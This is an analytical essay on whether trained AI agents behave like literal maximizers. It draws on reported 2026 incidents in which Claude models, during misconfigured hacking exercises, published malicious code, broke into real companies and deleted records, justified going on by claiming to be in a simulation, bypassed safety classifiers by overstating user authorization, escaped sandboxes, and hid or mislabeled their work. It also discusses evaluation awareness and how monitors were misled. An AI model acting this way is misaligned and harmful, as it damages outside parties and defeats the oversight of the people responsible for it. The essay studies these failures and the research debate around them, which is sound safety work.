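The most detailed evidence about persistence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had misconfigured them and left the internet open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

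Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a package of harmful code on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database. It ran into several obstacles along the way, and when one approach failed, it looked for another. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

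Yudkowsky and Soares expected training on long tasks to produce this kind of persistence. The models treated the boundary of the exercise as another obstacle, although the prompts had never stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another, or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. The version of Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident broke into outside systems after it found that it couldn't stop the task.

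Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, an exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30%. A literal maximizer would be expected to make the same choice every time it faced the same situation. Some of the variation arises because long runs diverge, so the model isn't always in the same situation when it has to decide. Even so, a system that breaks the rules in three runs out of ten looks more like an agent with competing tendencies than one that always acts on the smallest advantage.

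The incidents also show that a low average rate of harm can hide a high rate in particular situations. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Yet Mythos 5 did serious harm in most runs of an exercise designed to resemble its own incident. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the transcripts came from several models, but they probably differ mostly because few exercises combine an open internet connection with a task that has no legitimate solution.

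The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem as Anthropic. It had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest security tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access and could monitor tests as they ran.

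### Excuses and changes of mind

Throughout its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its view after showing separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

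Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This would be odd in a maximizer that cares only about the flag, because accurate beliefs about the internet connection would help it find the flag, and it wouldn't need an excuse for hurting anyone. Biased reasoning makes more sense in a system that is somewhat reluctant to do harm but more strongly driven to finish its task, as people often are when they talk themselves into something.

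Another possible explanation is that claiming to be in a simulation could help a model get away with breaking rules. Anthropic has automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and when it tried some of them on the Mythos 5 transcript, the reasoning led them to classify the behavior as causing no real harm. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight, but Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that outsiders wouldn't see its answers. Anthropic's studies of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that its writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state. The excuses are therefore evidence against a literal maximizer, but not decisive evidence.

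Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. It may have stopped because of a scruple, but a maximizer might also stop if it learned it was attacking real companies, because the flag was part of a fictional exercise and it would no longer expect to find the flag there.

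Opus 4.7 is a better test, because it had already recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, even though the clues made the attack no harder. The simpler explanation is that permission mattered to the model, though not enough for it to check whether it had any. A defender of the forecast could instead say that the clues changed what the model thought would count as success, or how likely it thought punishment was.

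An internal research model behaved even less consistently. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped its attack at once. In reruns, however, it usually carried on attacking, so the run in which it stopped is weak evidence of good character.

### Breaking small restrictions

The break-ins promised a large gain, at least by the standards of the exercise. The forecast of literal maximizing stands out more clearly where the gain is trivial, because many persistent agents would leave a minor restriction alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes behavior of this smaller kind. Claude had:

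- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

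These cases are some evidence against the view that models break rules only when the stakes are high. Getting around a limit on fetching web pages is similar to what the market-report agent did when it went online to improve its report by one point. But a report of violations doesn't list every time Claude met a similar limit and stopped, so it can't show how often Claude breaks such limits. It also can't show whether Claude would have done the same for a much smaller benefit.

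Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that, while employees were using the model internally, monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

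A rate below one in 10,000 may not rule out a literal maximizer, because most of those completions probably involved no rule worth breaking. If only one completion in 1,000 gave the model an opportunity to gain from a workaround, it could have used one in up to 10% of those cases. To test the forecast, Anthropic would have to count the opportunities as well as the violations.

Models also seem to find it easier to exploit an existing security gap than to create one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's recent internal tests for escapes from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find models exploiting sandboxes that people had misconfigured. The models may have shown restraint,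 but a maximizer that couldn't find a flaw in a sound sandbox would have behaved the same way. An outside tester later saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

Some violations don't serve the user's task. In simulated case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript. It uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. A test where the only reward for breaking a rule is a better score would miss violations with motives like this. Because these simulations were designed to bring out bad behavior, they don't show how common it is, but they suggest that models may have several aims and act on different ones in different circumstances.

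### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it was less prone than earlier models to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox so that models could reach credentials or files outside it. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

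The table shows this comparison alongside the other two between Claude models. Each row is a different test, so percentages can't be compared across rows.

| Test | Share of runs or scenarios with a violation |
|---|---|
| Computer tasks with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6%; Sonnet 4.6: 20.6%; Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
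| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The newest models did better in every row, and they were at least as capable as the older ones. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If greater capability by itself pushed models toward breaking rules whenever they stood to gain, these rates should have gone up.

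But these rates haven't fallen steadily either. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic describes it as an outlier for its poor performance on tests of reckless and biased behavior. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause. It thinks changes to its training environments account for the later improvement, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. At present, what developers reward seems to affect these rates at least as much as how capable the model is. This is a problem for the convergence forecast, though its defenders could say that the pressure toward maximizing becomes strong only at capability levels no model has reached.

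They could also say that the fall from 39% to 3.1% is what convergence would look like if breaking out didn't pay. In the quantal response model, an agent's odds of breaking a rule depend on λ, which measures how reliably it picks the better option, and on the difference in expected utility:

ln(odds of a violation) = λ × (EU(violate) − EU(obey))

The left side is about −0.45 for a violation rate of 39% and −3.44 for a rate of 3.1%. If violating the rule was worth 1 point less than obeying it for both models, then λ was 7.7 times as large for the newer model, which would make it much closer to a maximizer. Alternatively, λ might have been the same for both models, while the difference in value between obeying and violating the rule was 7.7 times as large for the newer one.

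Developers could find out which kind of model they have by making violations more rewarding. If they added 2 points to the value of a violation, the near-maximizer would gain 1 point from it and break the rule about 97% of the time. The model that dislikes violations would still lose 5.7 points and break the rule about 7% of the time. The two models behave identically in the original test, but only the second would be safe to leave with a tempting opportunity. Real models needn't follow this formula, but under any formula, developers can't tell from a single violation rate whether a model dislikes breaking the rule or just had nothing to gain by it.

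### When a model suspects a test

All these rates come from tests or monitored use, and recent models often realize they may be in a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a maximizer wants to keep access to its tools and expects its developers to retrain it or lock it down if it misbehaves in a test. It then has good reason to follow the rules whenever it suspects a test. A model that sincerely respects the rules will follow them too, so good behavior in such a test is hardly any evidence about which kind of model the developers have.

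A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and write r₁ for its violation rate in those cases and r₂ for its rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is:

r = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

If the model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, and it suspected one in 96% of cases, then all the violations behind the 3.1% rate in the weakened sandbox came from the other 4% of cases. Its violation rate in those cases, r₂, would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. This is an extreme case, because AISI's 96% figure comes from different tests, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. If suspicion changed nothing, r₂ would be 3.1%.

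The effect of suspicion on a model's behavior matters more than the suspicion itself, but is harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one attempt. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine each model's internal activity during its automated behavioral audit, and an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

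If suspicion stopped violations in 43% of sandbox scenarios and had no effect in the rest, the rate in the rest would be 0.031 / 0.57, or about 5.4%. This is far less alarming than 78%, but it also applies a figure from one test to another. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse when they believe a situation isn't real. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. This belief can make a model more reckless in a hacking exercise, but it might make the model more careful in what looks like a test of its honesty. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks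 Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To check whether Claude does, developers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real use, or a way to change only a model's belief about its situation.

Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, since much of what a model does there has real consequences. But AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Mythos 5.1 was one of the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, a low rate of detected violations would be weaker evidence than before that violations are rare.

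### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the rating on eight claims, and its system cards for later models update them. The report divides the misalignment that could arise naturally in training into three kinds:

- Misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, such as recklessness. It certainly exists, but Anthropic expects it to do little catastrophic harm and thinks that its safeguards would probably catch what there was.
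- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic again expects little harm and thinks its safeguards would probably work.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

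The other claims are that models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight, that the report covers the main ways harm could happen, and that the risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low.

Much of the rest depends on the claim about secrecy, because the absence of severe misalignment in Anthropic's tests and monitoring is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have been detected. The break-ins partly support Anthropic's claim, since the models left long, readable records of what they were doing. But Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment that severe. They had never included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The report also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

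The rating is a forecast. For each kind of misalignment, the risk depends roughly on three things:

risk = P(it exists) × P(it attempts a catastrophe) × P(the safeguards fail)

Anthropic describes these factors in words, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment, a 50% chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2%. Someone applying a design standard would assume that the model is hostile and would attempt a catastrophe, so they would consider only the 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The same safeguards could therefore justify a "low" risk rating and still fail the standard.

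Anthropic's reaction to the break-ins also shows that it is forecasting. It raised its risk rating from very low to low because the incidents had made it less certain about its models. A design standard would have stayed the same, since a designer who assumed a maximizer would already have expected it to use any open internet connection it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low in September, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November.

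Part of Anthropic's argument would be weaker against a maximizer than against the models Anthropic believes it has. For reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors are watching, and that Anthropic would then notice at least one and act. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten. A reckless model that repeatedly crosses the same boundary might well make ten such attempts, but a maximizer that knew which attempts the monitor would miss would make only those, and one might be enough to cause the harm.

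It is also unclear how to turn these measurements into a risk rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that judgments about whether a slightly better model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes". A 3.1% violation rate in a weakened sandbox can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe without assumptions about how often such opportunities arise in real use, how much harm one violation could do, and how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

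Anthropic follows something closer to a design standard when it builds particular safeguards. It now has a classifier that is meant to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can still miss cases, but it doesn't depend on the model's motives or on whether the model believes the situation is real. When Anthropic tried its new blocking monitors on the earlier incidents, they reliably caught the behavior. This included the incident involving Mythos 5, whose written reasoning had misled the monitors that reviewed it afterward.

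## Whether the standard misdirects safety research

A design standard can be correct and still be a poor thing to work on. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers that year. With so few people, a year that one of them spends making a design safe against a maximizer is a year lost to some other problem. Critics think the field has spent too many years this way. Their case needs four claims:

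1. Trained systems differ so much from a maximizer that a solution for one is of little use for the other.
2. The standard leads researchers to reject measures that would reduce the danger without removing it.
3. Work on the standard displaces work on problems that are likelier or easier to solve.
4. Enough researchers follow the standard for this to matter.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, a solution might carry over well to real systems but take so long to find that researchers should have looked for something else.

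### A method that works 99% of the time

Quintin Pope argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't adapt to make the method fail more often. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, by contrast, will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Researchers who rejected the training method because of the remaining 1% would be treating a fixed failure rate as a vulnerability that someone was about to exploit.

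He is right about a single use. But if developers used the method for 20 training runs, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%, and they might not notice the failure. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what the failed model could do.

The argument doesn't cover every part of training, though. Suppose developers use one AI to grade another's answers, and the grader is right about 99% of possible answers. Training pushes the second AI toward whatever gets high grades, including bad answers that the grader mistakes for good ones, so it finds these rare errors even though nobody is trying to exploit them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the general point that the "adversary" may be only "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. A 99% success rate is therefore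 much less reassuring for a grader used in training than for a whole training method.

Pope also denies that a good AI has to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI might likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt its values. As evidence, he observed in 2023 that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations toward contexts where it would break its own rules. That was a fair description of a chatbot, but the agents that broke into real companies during Anthropic's security exercises spent hours searching for ways past obstacles. They showed no sign, however, of trying to corrupt their own values.

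Pope also worries that habitual pessimism rules out methods that would have worked. Classical learning theory wrongly implied that very large neural networks would memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, an image-making method that trains two networks against each other, had been too finicky to work on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got them working in less than a day. Pope picked these examples because the pessimism was misplaced, so they can't show how often pessimists are wrong. Neither can examples of the opposite mistake, such as the engineers who dismissed timing attacks on web servers.

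### Reasoning from an unlimited AI

Advocates of an approach they call pragmatic AI safety object when researchers dismiss a safety measure because an infinitely powerful adversary would defeat it. The advocates call this asymptotic reasoning, after the branch of mathematics that studies what happens as a quantity grows without limit. They accept that imagining an all-powerful AI can be useful, but they don't want every research program to be based on it.

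One problem with the worst-case standard is that it does not count partial progress. Suppose a change to a system cuts its chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. The average wait for a catastrophe rises from 1,000 years to 10,000, but a researcher who asked only whether the system would fail against an unlimited adversary would see no difference.

Another objection to the standard is that defenses can improve too. A profit-maximizing company doesn't usually hire hitmen to kill its competitors' executives, because a government watches for such crimes. AI systems could similarly monitor other AI systems for lies or attempts to gain power. If the monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch, the gap between them matters more than how capable either one is. A researcher who lets the attacker's ability grow without limit while holding the defender's fixed has assumed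 that the defense will fail. Advocates of this objection concede that nothing is likely to restrain an AI far more intelligent than all the others, and that the monitors might collude with the systems they watch.

Collusion is a serious difficulty for proposals to set AIs against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does than if both do. Arbital cites formal results in which certain agents cooperate even when they play only once, and concludes that superintelligent systems could probably coordinate. It also says that people who make these proposals seldom work through what the AIs could do in response. But this argument is about very advanced systems, so it gives no reason to reject watchers for the agents that companies sell now.

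The advocates' last complaint is that nobody can test a method on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so researchers can't easily tell whether they are making progress. They add that research on superintelligence does little to improve safety habits among the engineers who will build advanced AI, and that if a crisis comes, policymakers will want methods that people have already tried.

### The prison with a camera in one room

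Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) defends the security view against a similar optimism, the belief that any improvement in people's understanding of AI makes it both more useful and safer. Pace thinks this holds in most engineering. It may not hold for AI because a badly built AI, unlike a badly built bridge, might look for its own weak points, hide them from the engineers, and wait for a good moment to fail.

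He compares the situation to a prison where inmates do maintenance work for the staff. If the guards watch office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish bad work, so the work improves. But inmates who planned to dig a tunnel from block 17 will just dig it from block 18, so the prison is no more secure. Tools for seeing inside a neural network could have the same limitation if they reveal what happens in some parts of the network and unwanted reasoning can occur in others.

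Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had argued that engineers could add new terms to an AI's objective when it misbehaved, unless they were rather incompetent. Pace replies that patching works for ordinary malfunctions, but that a powerful adversary exploiting a flaw may already be inside the system by the time anyone notices.

This weakens the case for partial measures but doesn't refute it. The guards' camera achieves nothing only if the inmates can dig just as easily from another room. Otherwise, it may force them to dig a longer tunnel through harder ground, and a few more cameras may leave only one place to dig, where the guards can post a sentry. The pragmatists recommend measures like these, which make an attack harder without trying to make it impossible.

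A commenter on the essay argued that developers could try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. Progress might be gradual enough for people to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, or capable systems might turn out not to have explicit goals. Developers would then need very low failure rates, but they wouldn't need security against a system trying to beat them. The commenter added that sudden jumps in capability would make them much less optimistic.

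Another participant replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, but thinks that doing so is most of the difficulty and wants methods that would still work if it proved harder than expected. The first commenter agreed that this extra margin would be desirable, which left the two sides disagreeing mainly about how much time and effort it would take. The commenter expected it to add a lot of both, and called it an empirical question whether there was time to spare.

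### Failing for one reason or another

The clearest statement of the argument about the standard's burden is the Arbital comment that contrasts methods nobody will use with methods that have a hidden flaw. On this view, extra caution may only change the cause of failure from a hidden flaw to lack of use.

Suppose that a safety method succeeds only if developers adopt it and it has no fatal flaw:

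P(success) = P(adopted) × P(no fatal flaw | adopted)

If these probabilities are 10% and 50%, the chance of success is 5%. A year's work on making the method cheaper might raise the first to 20%, and the chance of success to 10%. A year's work on security that raised the second to 60% would bring the chance of success only to 6%. But if the probabilities were 90% and 10%, the security work would be far better. Raising the first by 10 points would then increase the chance of success from 9% to 10%, while raising the second by 10 points would increase it to 18%. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind of research without estimates of these numbers.

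The commenter thought a defender of the security work would have to show that failure is certain unless someone deals with the hidden flaws, or that these flaws are a likelier cause of failure than other problems, or easier to fix. In the commenter's view, nobody had really shown any of these, and the attempts depended on implausible forecasts of very rapid AI progress. A designer can ignore some forecasts when deciding whether a particular system is safe, but they matter when deciding whether researchers should work on meeting the standard or on other problems.

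Yudkowsky's reply, in effect, is that people who put off security never get it. His *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) continues the dialogue with Coral, the security expert. A startup is building drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, and it plans to think about security once it has a working prototype. Coral objects that robustness isn't something one can "bolt onto software as an afterthought", because the developers have to build it into every part that an attacker can reach and every part that those parts interact with.

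Security also limits a system's size. According to Coral, OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose operating system, can do, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with the care they insist on. For a novel project, she expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. The pragmatists partly agree with her, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

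But Coral is talking about products. A researcher who looks for workable methods first hasn't shipped anything, and can discard the insecure ones later. The risk is that companies will quickly adopt the first method that works and build everything else on it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers in 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice. Anyone who planned to find a workable method first and secure it later had only a few years to secure it.

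Coral does allow developers to fix bugs as they appear if their software handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't hurt anyone. One reader thought this was still too strict. The reader pointed out that banks' yearly fraud losses are a tiny fraction of their costs, so they buy some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that security experts recommend. Another reader worried that small holes might unexpectedly grow. The banks' approach makes sense when losses are visible, limited and easy to reimburse. Some AI failures, such as a botched hotel booking, meet those conditions, but losing control of a very capable system would not.

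### Where extra effort does the most good

Coral also explains why her advice would do the drone company almost no good. Chances of success often follow a logistic curve, on which effort multiplies the odds instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and x measures how favorable the situation is, including the effort people have put in. The slope of the curve, p(1 − p), gives the benefit of a little more effort. The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at even odds and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 at a 1% or 99% chance of success, so a little extra effort matters about 25 times more at even odds than at either extreme.

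Large efforts follow the same pattern less closely. Coral puts the odds against the drone company at a million to one and guesses that good advice might improve them fivefold. The table shows the effect of a fivefold improvement from different starting odds.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
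| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

Yudkowsky's curve can be a reason not to work on maximizers. Suppose a researcher gives people a 1% chance of making a maximizer safe and a 50% chance of making a merely persistent system safe. Suppose also that a little effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in either case, but that work on one kind of system doesn't help with the other. The researcher should then work on maximizers only if AI is at least 25 times as likely to be a maximizer as a persistent system. If AI must be one or the other, the probability of a maximizer would have to be above about 96%.

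The conclusion for optimists is nearly the opposite. Pope puts the chance of disaster at around 5%. Someone who gave ordinary systems a 95% chance of turning out well, and maximizers an even chance, should work on maximizers if the probability of getting one is above about 16%. This is a version of Shlegeris's reason for optimists to prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect. Under this curve, working on the maximizer standard makes sense for people who think it is hard but achievable, while those who think it is nearly hopeless should work on almost anything else. The case for working on maximizers is stronger in both examples if a solution for them also protects people from other systems.

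A single safeguard needs a simpler calculation. Suppose it costs 5 units and has a 50% chance of averting a loss of 1,000 if a threat is real. If P is the probability of the threat:

expected saving = P × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500P

The safeguard is worth adding if 500P is more than 5, which means that P only has to exceed 1%. The 5 should include side effects, such as any crowding out of good behavior, but a loss this large can justify the safeguard even if those side effects are substantial.

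Either of two changes makes the threshold much higher. If the safeguard has only a 1% chance of working against a maximizer, the expected saving is 10P, and P must exceed 50%. If instead the same 5 units could avert an expected loss of 50 from ordinary mistakes, the safeguard is the better choice only when 500P is more than 50, so P must exceed 10%. A research group with a fixed staff always faces this second kind of choice. The insurance argument works well for a measure that takes few resources and has a good chance of success, such as a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a sandbox. It works badly for a research program that might spend decades on a problem that may have no solution. Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits applies to that use of the argument.

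The stakes are higher in public policy, where a precaution can do harm as well as waste effort. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI is "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and that if so, drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Suppose such a measure would prevent 500 units of harm if the danger is real and cause 50 if it isn't. If P is the probability that the danger is real, the measure is worth taking when 500P is more than 50(1 − P), which means P is above about 9%. The essay describes its predictions as a median outcome and gives no probabilities. A median forecast can be accurate and still leave a 9% chance of something much worse, so the essay's forecast alone doesn't settle whether the measure is a mistake. The essay does show why the measure's supporters can't treat its harms as zero.

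### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Adversarial machine learning has spent a decade trying to meet a worst-case standard. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented the field's history to AI safety researchers as a warning.

The field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Carlini showed a photograph of a cat that a leading model classified correctly with 88% confidence. After changes too small for people to see, the same model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and an attacker finds such changes by using the same algorithm to adjust the picture's pixels so that the errors increase.

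Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in about ten years. Defenses against a standard set of attacks seemed to be improving steadily until 2020, when progress stalled. Many of the published defenses didn't work at all. One had appeared at a top security conference that year, and its model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack, the model's accuracy rose instead of falling. He changed one character in the code so that the attack pushed the pixels in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

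Critics of the maximizer standard can find a lot of support in Carlini's comments on adversarial examples research. He suggested that the field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who could see the whole model and change any pixel. He urged AI safety researchers to choose problems that don't also require solving adversarial examples, warning that if a problem does, "you're going to lose."

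Yet Carlini recommended thinking about adversaries as a way to estimate the true worst case, because if someone who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't do it either. That is correct for his field, where an attacker can supply any picture that chance could. It would not be correct for a penalty, which can deter a competent attacker and fail to stop a careless one. The defense that he broke with one character had passed its designers' tests because their attack pushed the pixels in the wrong direction. If nobody had tried the other direction, people might have relied on the defense.

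His field's record is therefore evidence against making the worst case a research goal, but it supports using it as a test. A laboratory can attack its safeguards as hard as it knows how, record how much effort it took to break them, and use the best one it has, without waiting for one that nobody can break. Carlini feared that even this would be harder for language models. He could tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model, partly because nobody can write down a formula for "gives instructions for building a bomb". However, text gives an attacker fewer possibilities than images, so the defenses might be easier to build.

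### The reactor accident that regulators neglected

The nuclear industry's focus on worst-case accidents contributed to the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor overheated and was badly damaged in March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found "a major flaw" in how the industry and its regulators approached safety. They had studied the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water, and came to believe that if they could control those accidents, they didn't need to analyze lesser ones.

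The accident began when a valve opened to relieve pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators believed it had closed. The emergency cooling system came on automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency cooling system alone.

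A large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can deal with it, while a small leak gives people time to act and to make mistakes. Preparing for large breaks had therefore not prepared anyone for small leaks. Small leaks were also much more likely, as a government study had reported in 1974, and the study found that their consequences could be equally serious. The Commission noted that, by the study's figures, American reactors had run long enough by 1979 that people should have expected an accident of this kind.

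Thomas Pigford, a member of the Commission, pointed out in his *Supplemental View* that experts had analyzed and predicted such accidents before 1979. This makes the precedent more useful, because it shows that the problem was a lack of attention to existing knowledge, which didn't reach the operators. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had urged it to send operators clear instructions after a similar incident elsewhere, but the company never sent them.

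Like the stuck valve, the four break-ins during Anthropic's security exercises began with an ordinary fault. Somebody misconfigured an exercise, and a model that was trying to finish its task went through the opening. A researcher who thought only about a brilliant AI plotting its escape might have overlooked both the misconfiguration and the danger from a model trying to finish its task.

But the regulators took the biggest failure as their worst case, whereas a maximizer looks for any failure that works, however small. Someone who had searched for any sequence of events that could damage the core might well have found the stuck valve. The Commission recommended treating nuclear power as dangerous by nature and continually asking whether the existing safeguards were enough, which is close to a security mindset. It also quoted a regulator who said that safety analyses had left out the operators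 because his colleagues assumed operators could only help, so leaving them out seemed conservative. An AI designer who models a perfect maximizer but leaves out careless users or the AI's own mistakes could make a similar error.

### What safety researchers work on now

The claim that the maximizer standard distorts research is partly about how people spend their time, and the available counts give it little support for recent years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts notable events in the field by subject. Foundations and strategy, the category most likely to include abstract work on maximizers, fell from 67% of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6% between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. These shares don't measure people or money, and such a broad category must include plenty of work unrelated to maximizers. Still, such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the idea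 that theory about ideal agents dominates the field today.

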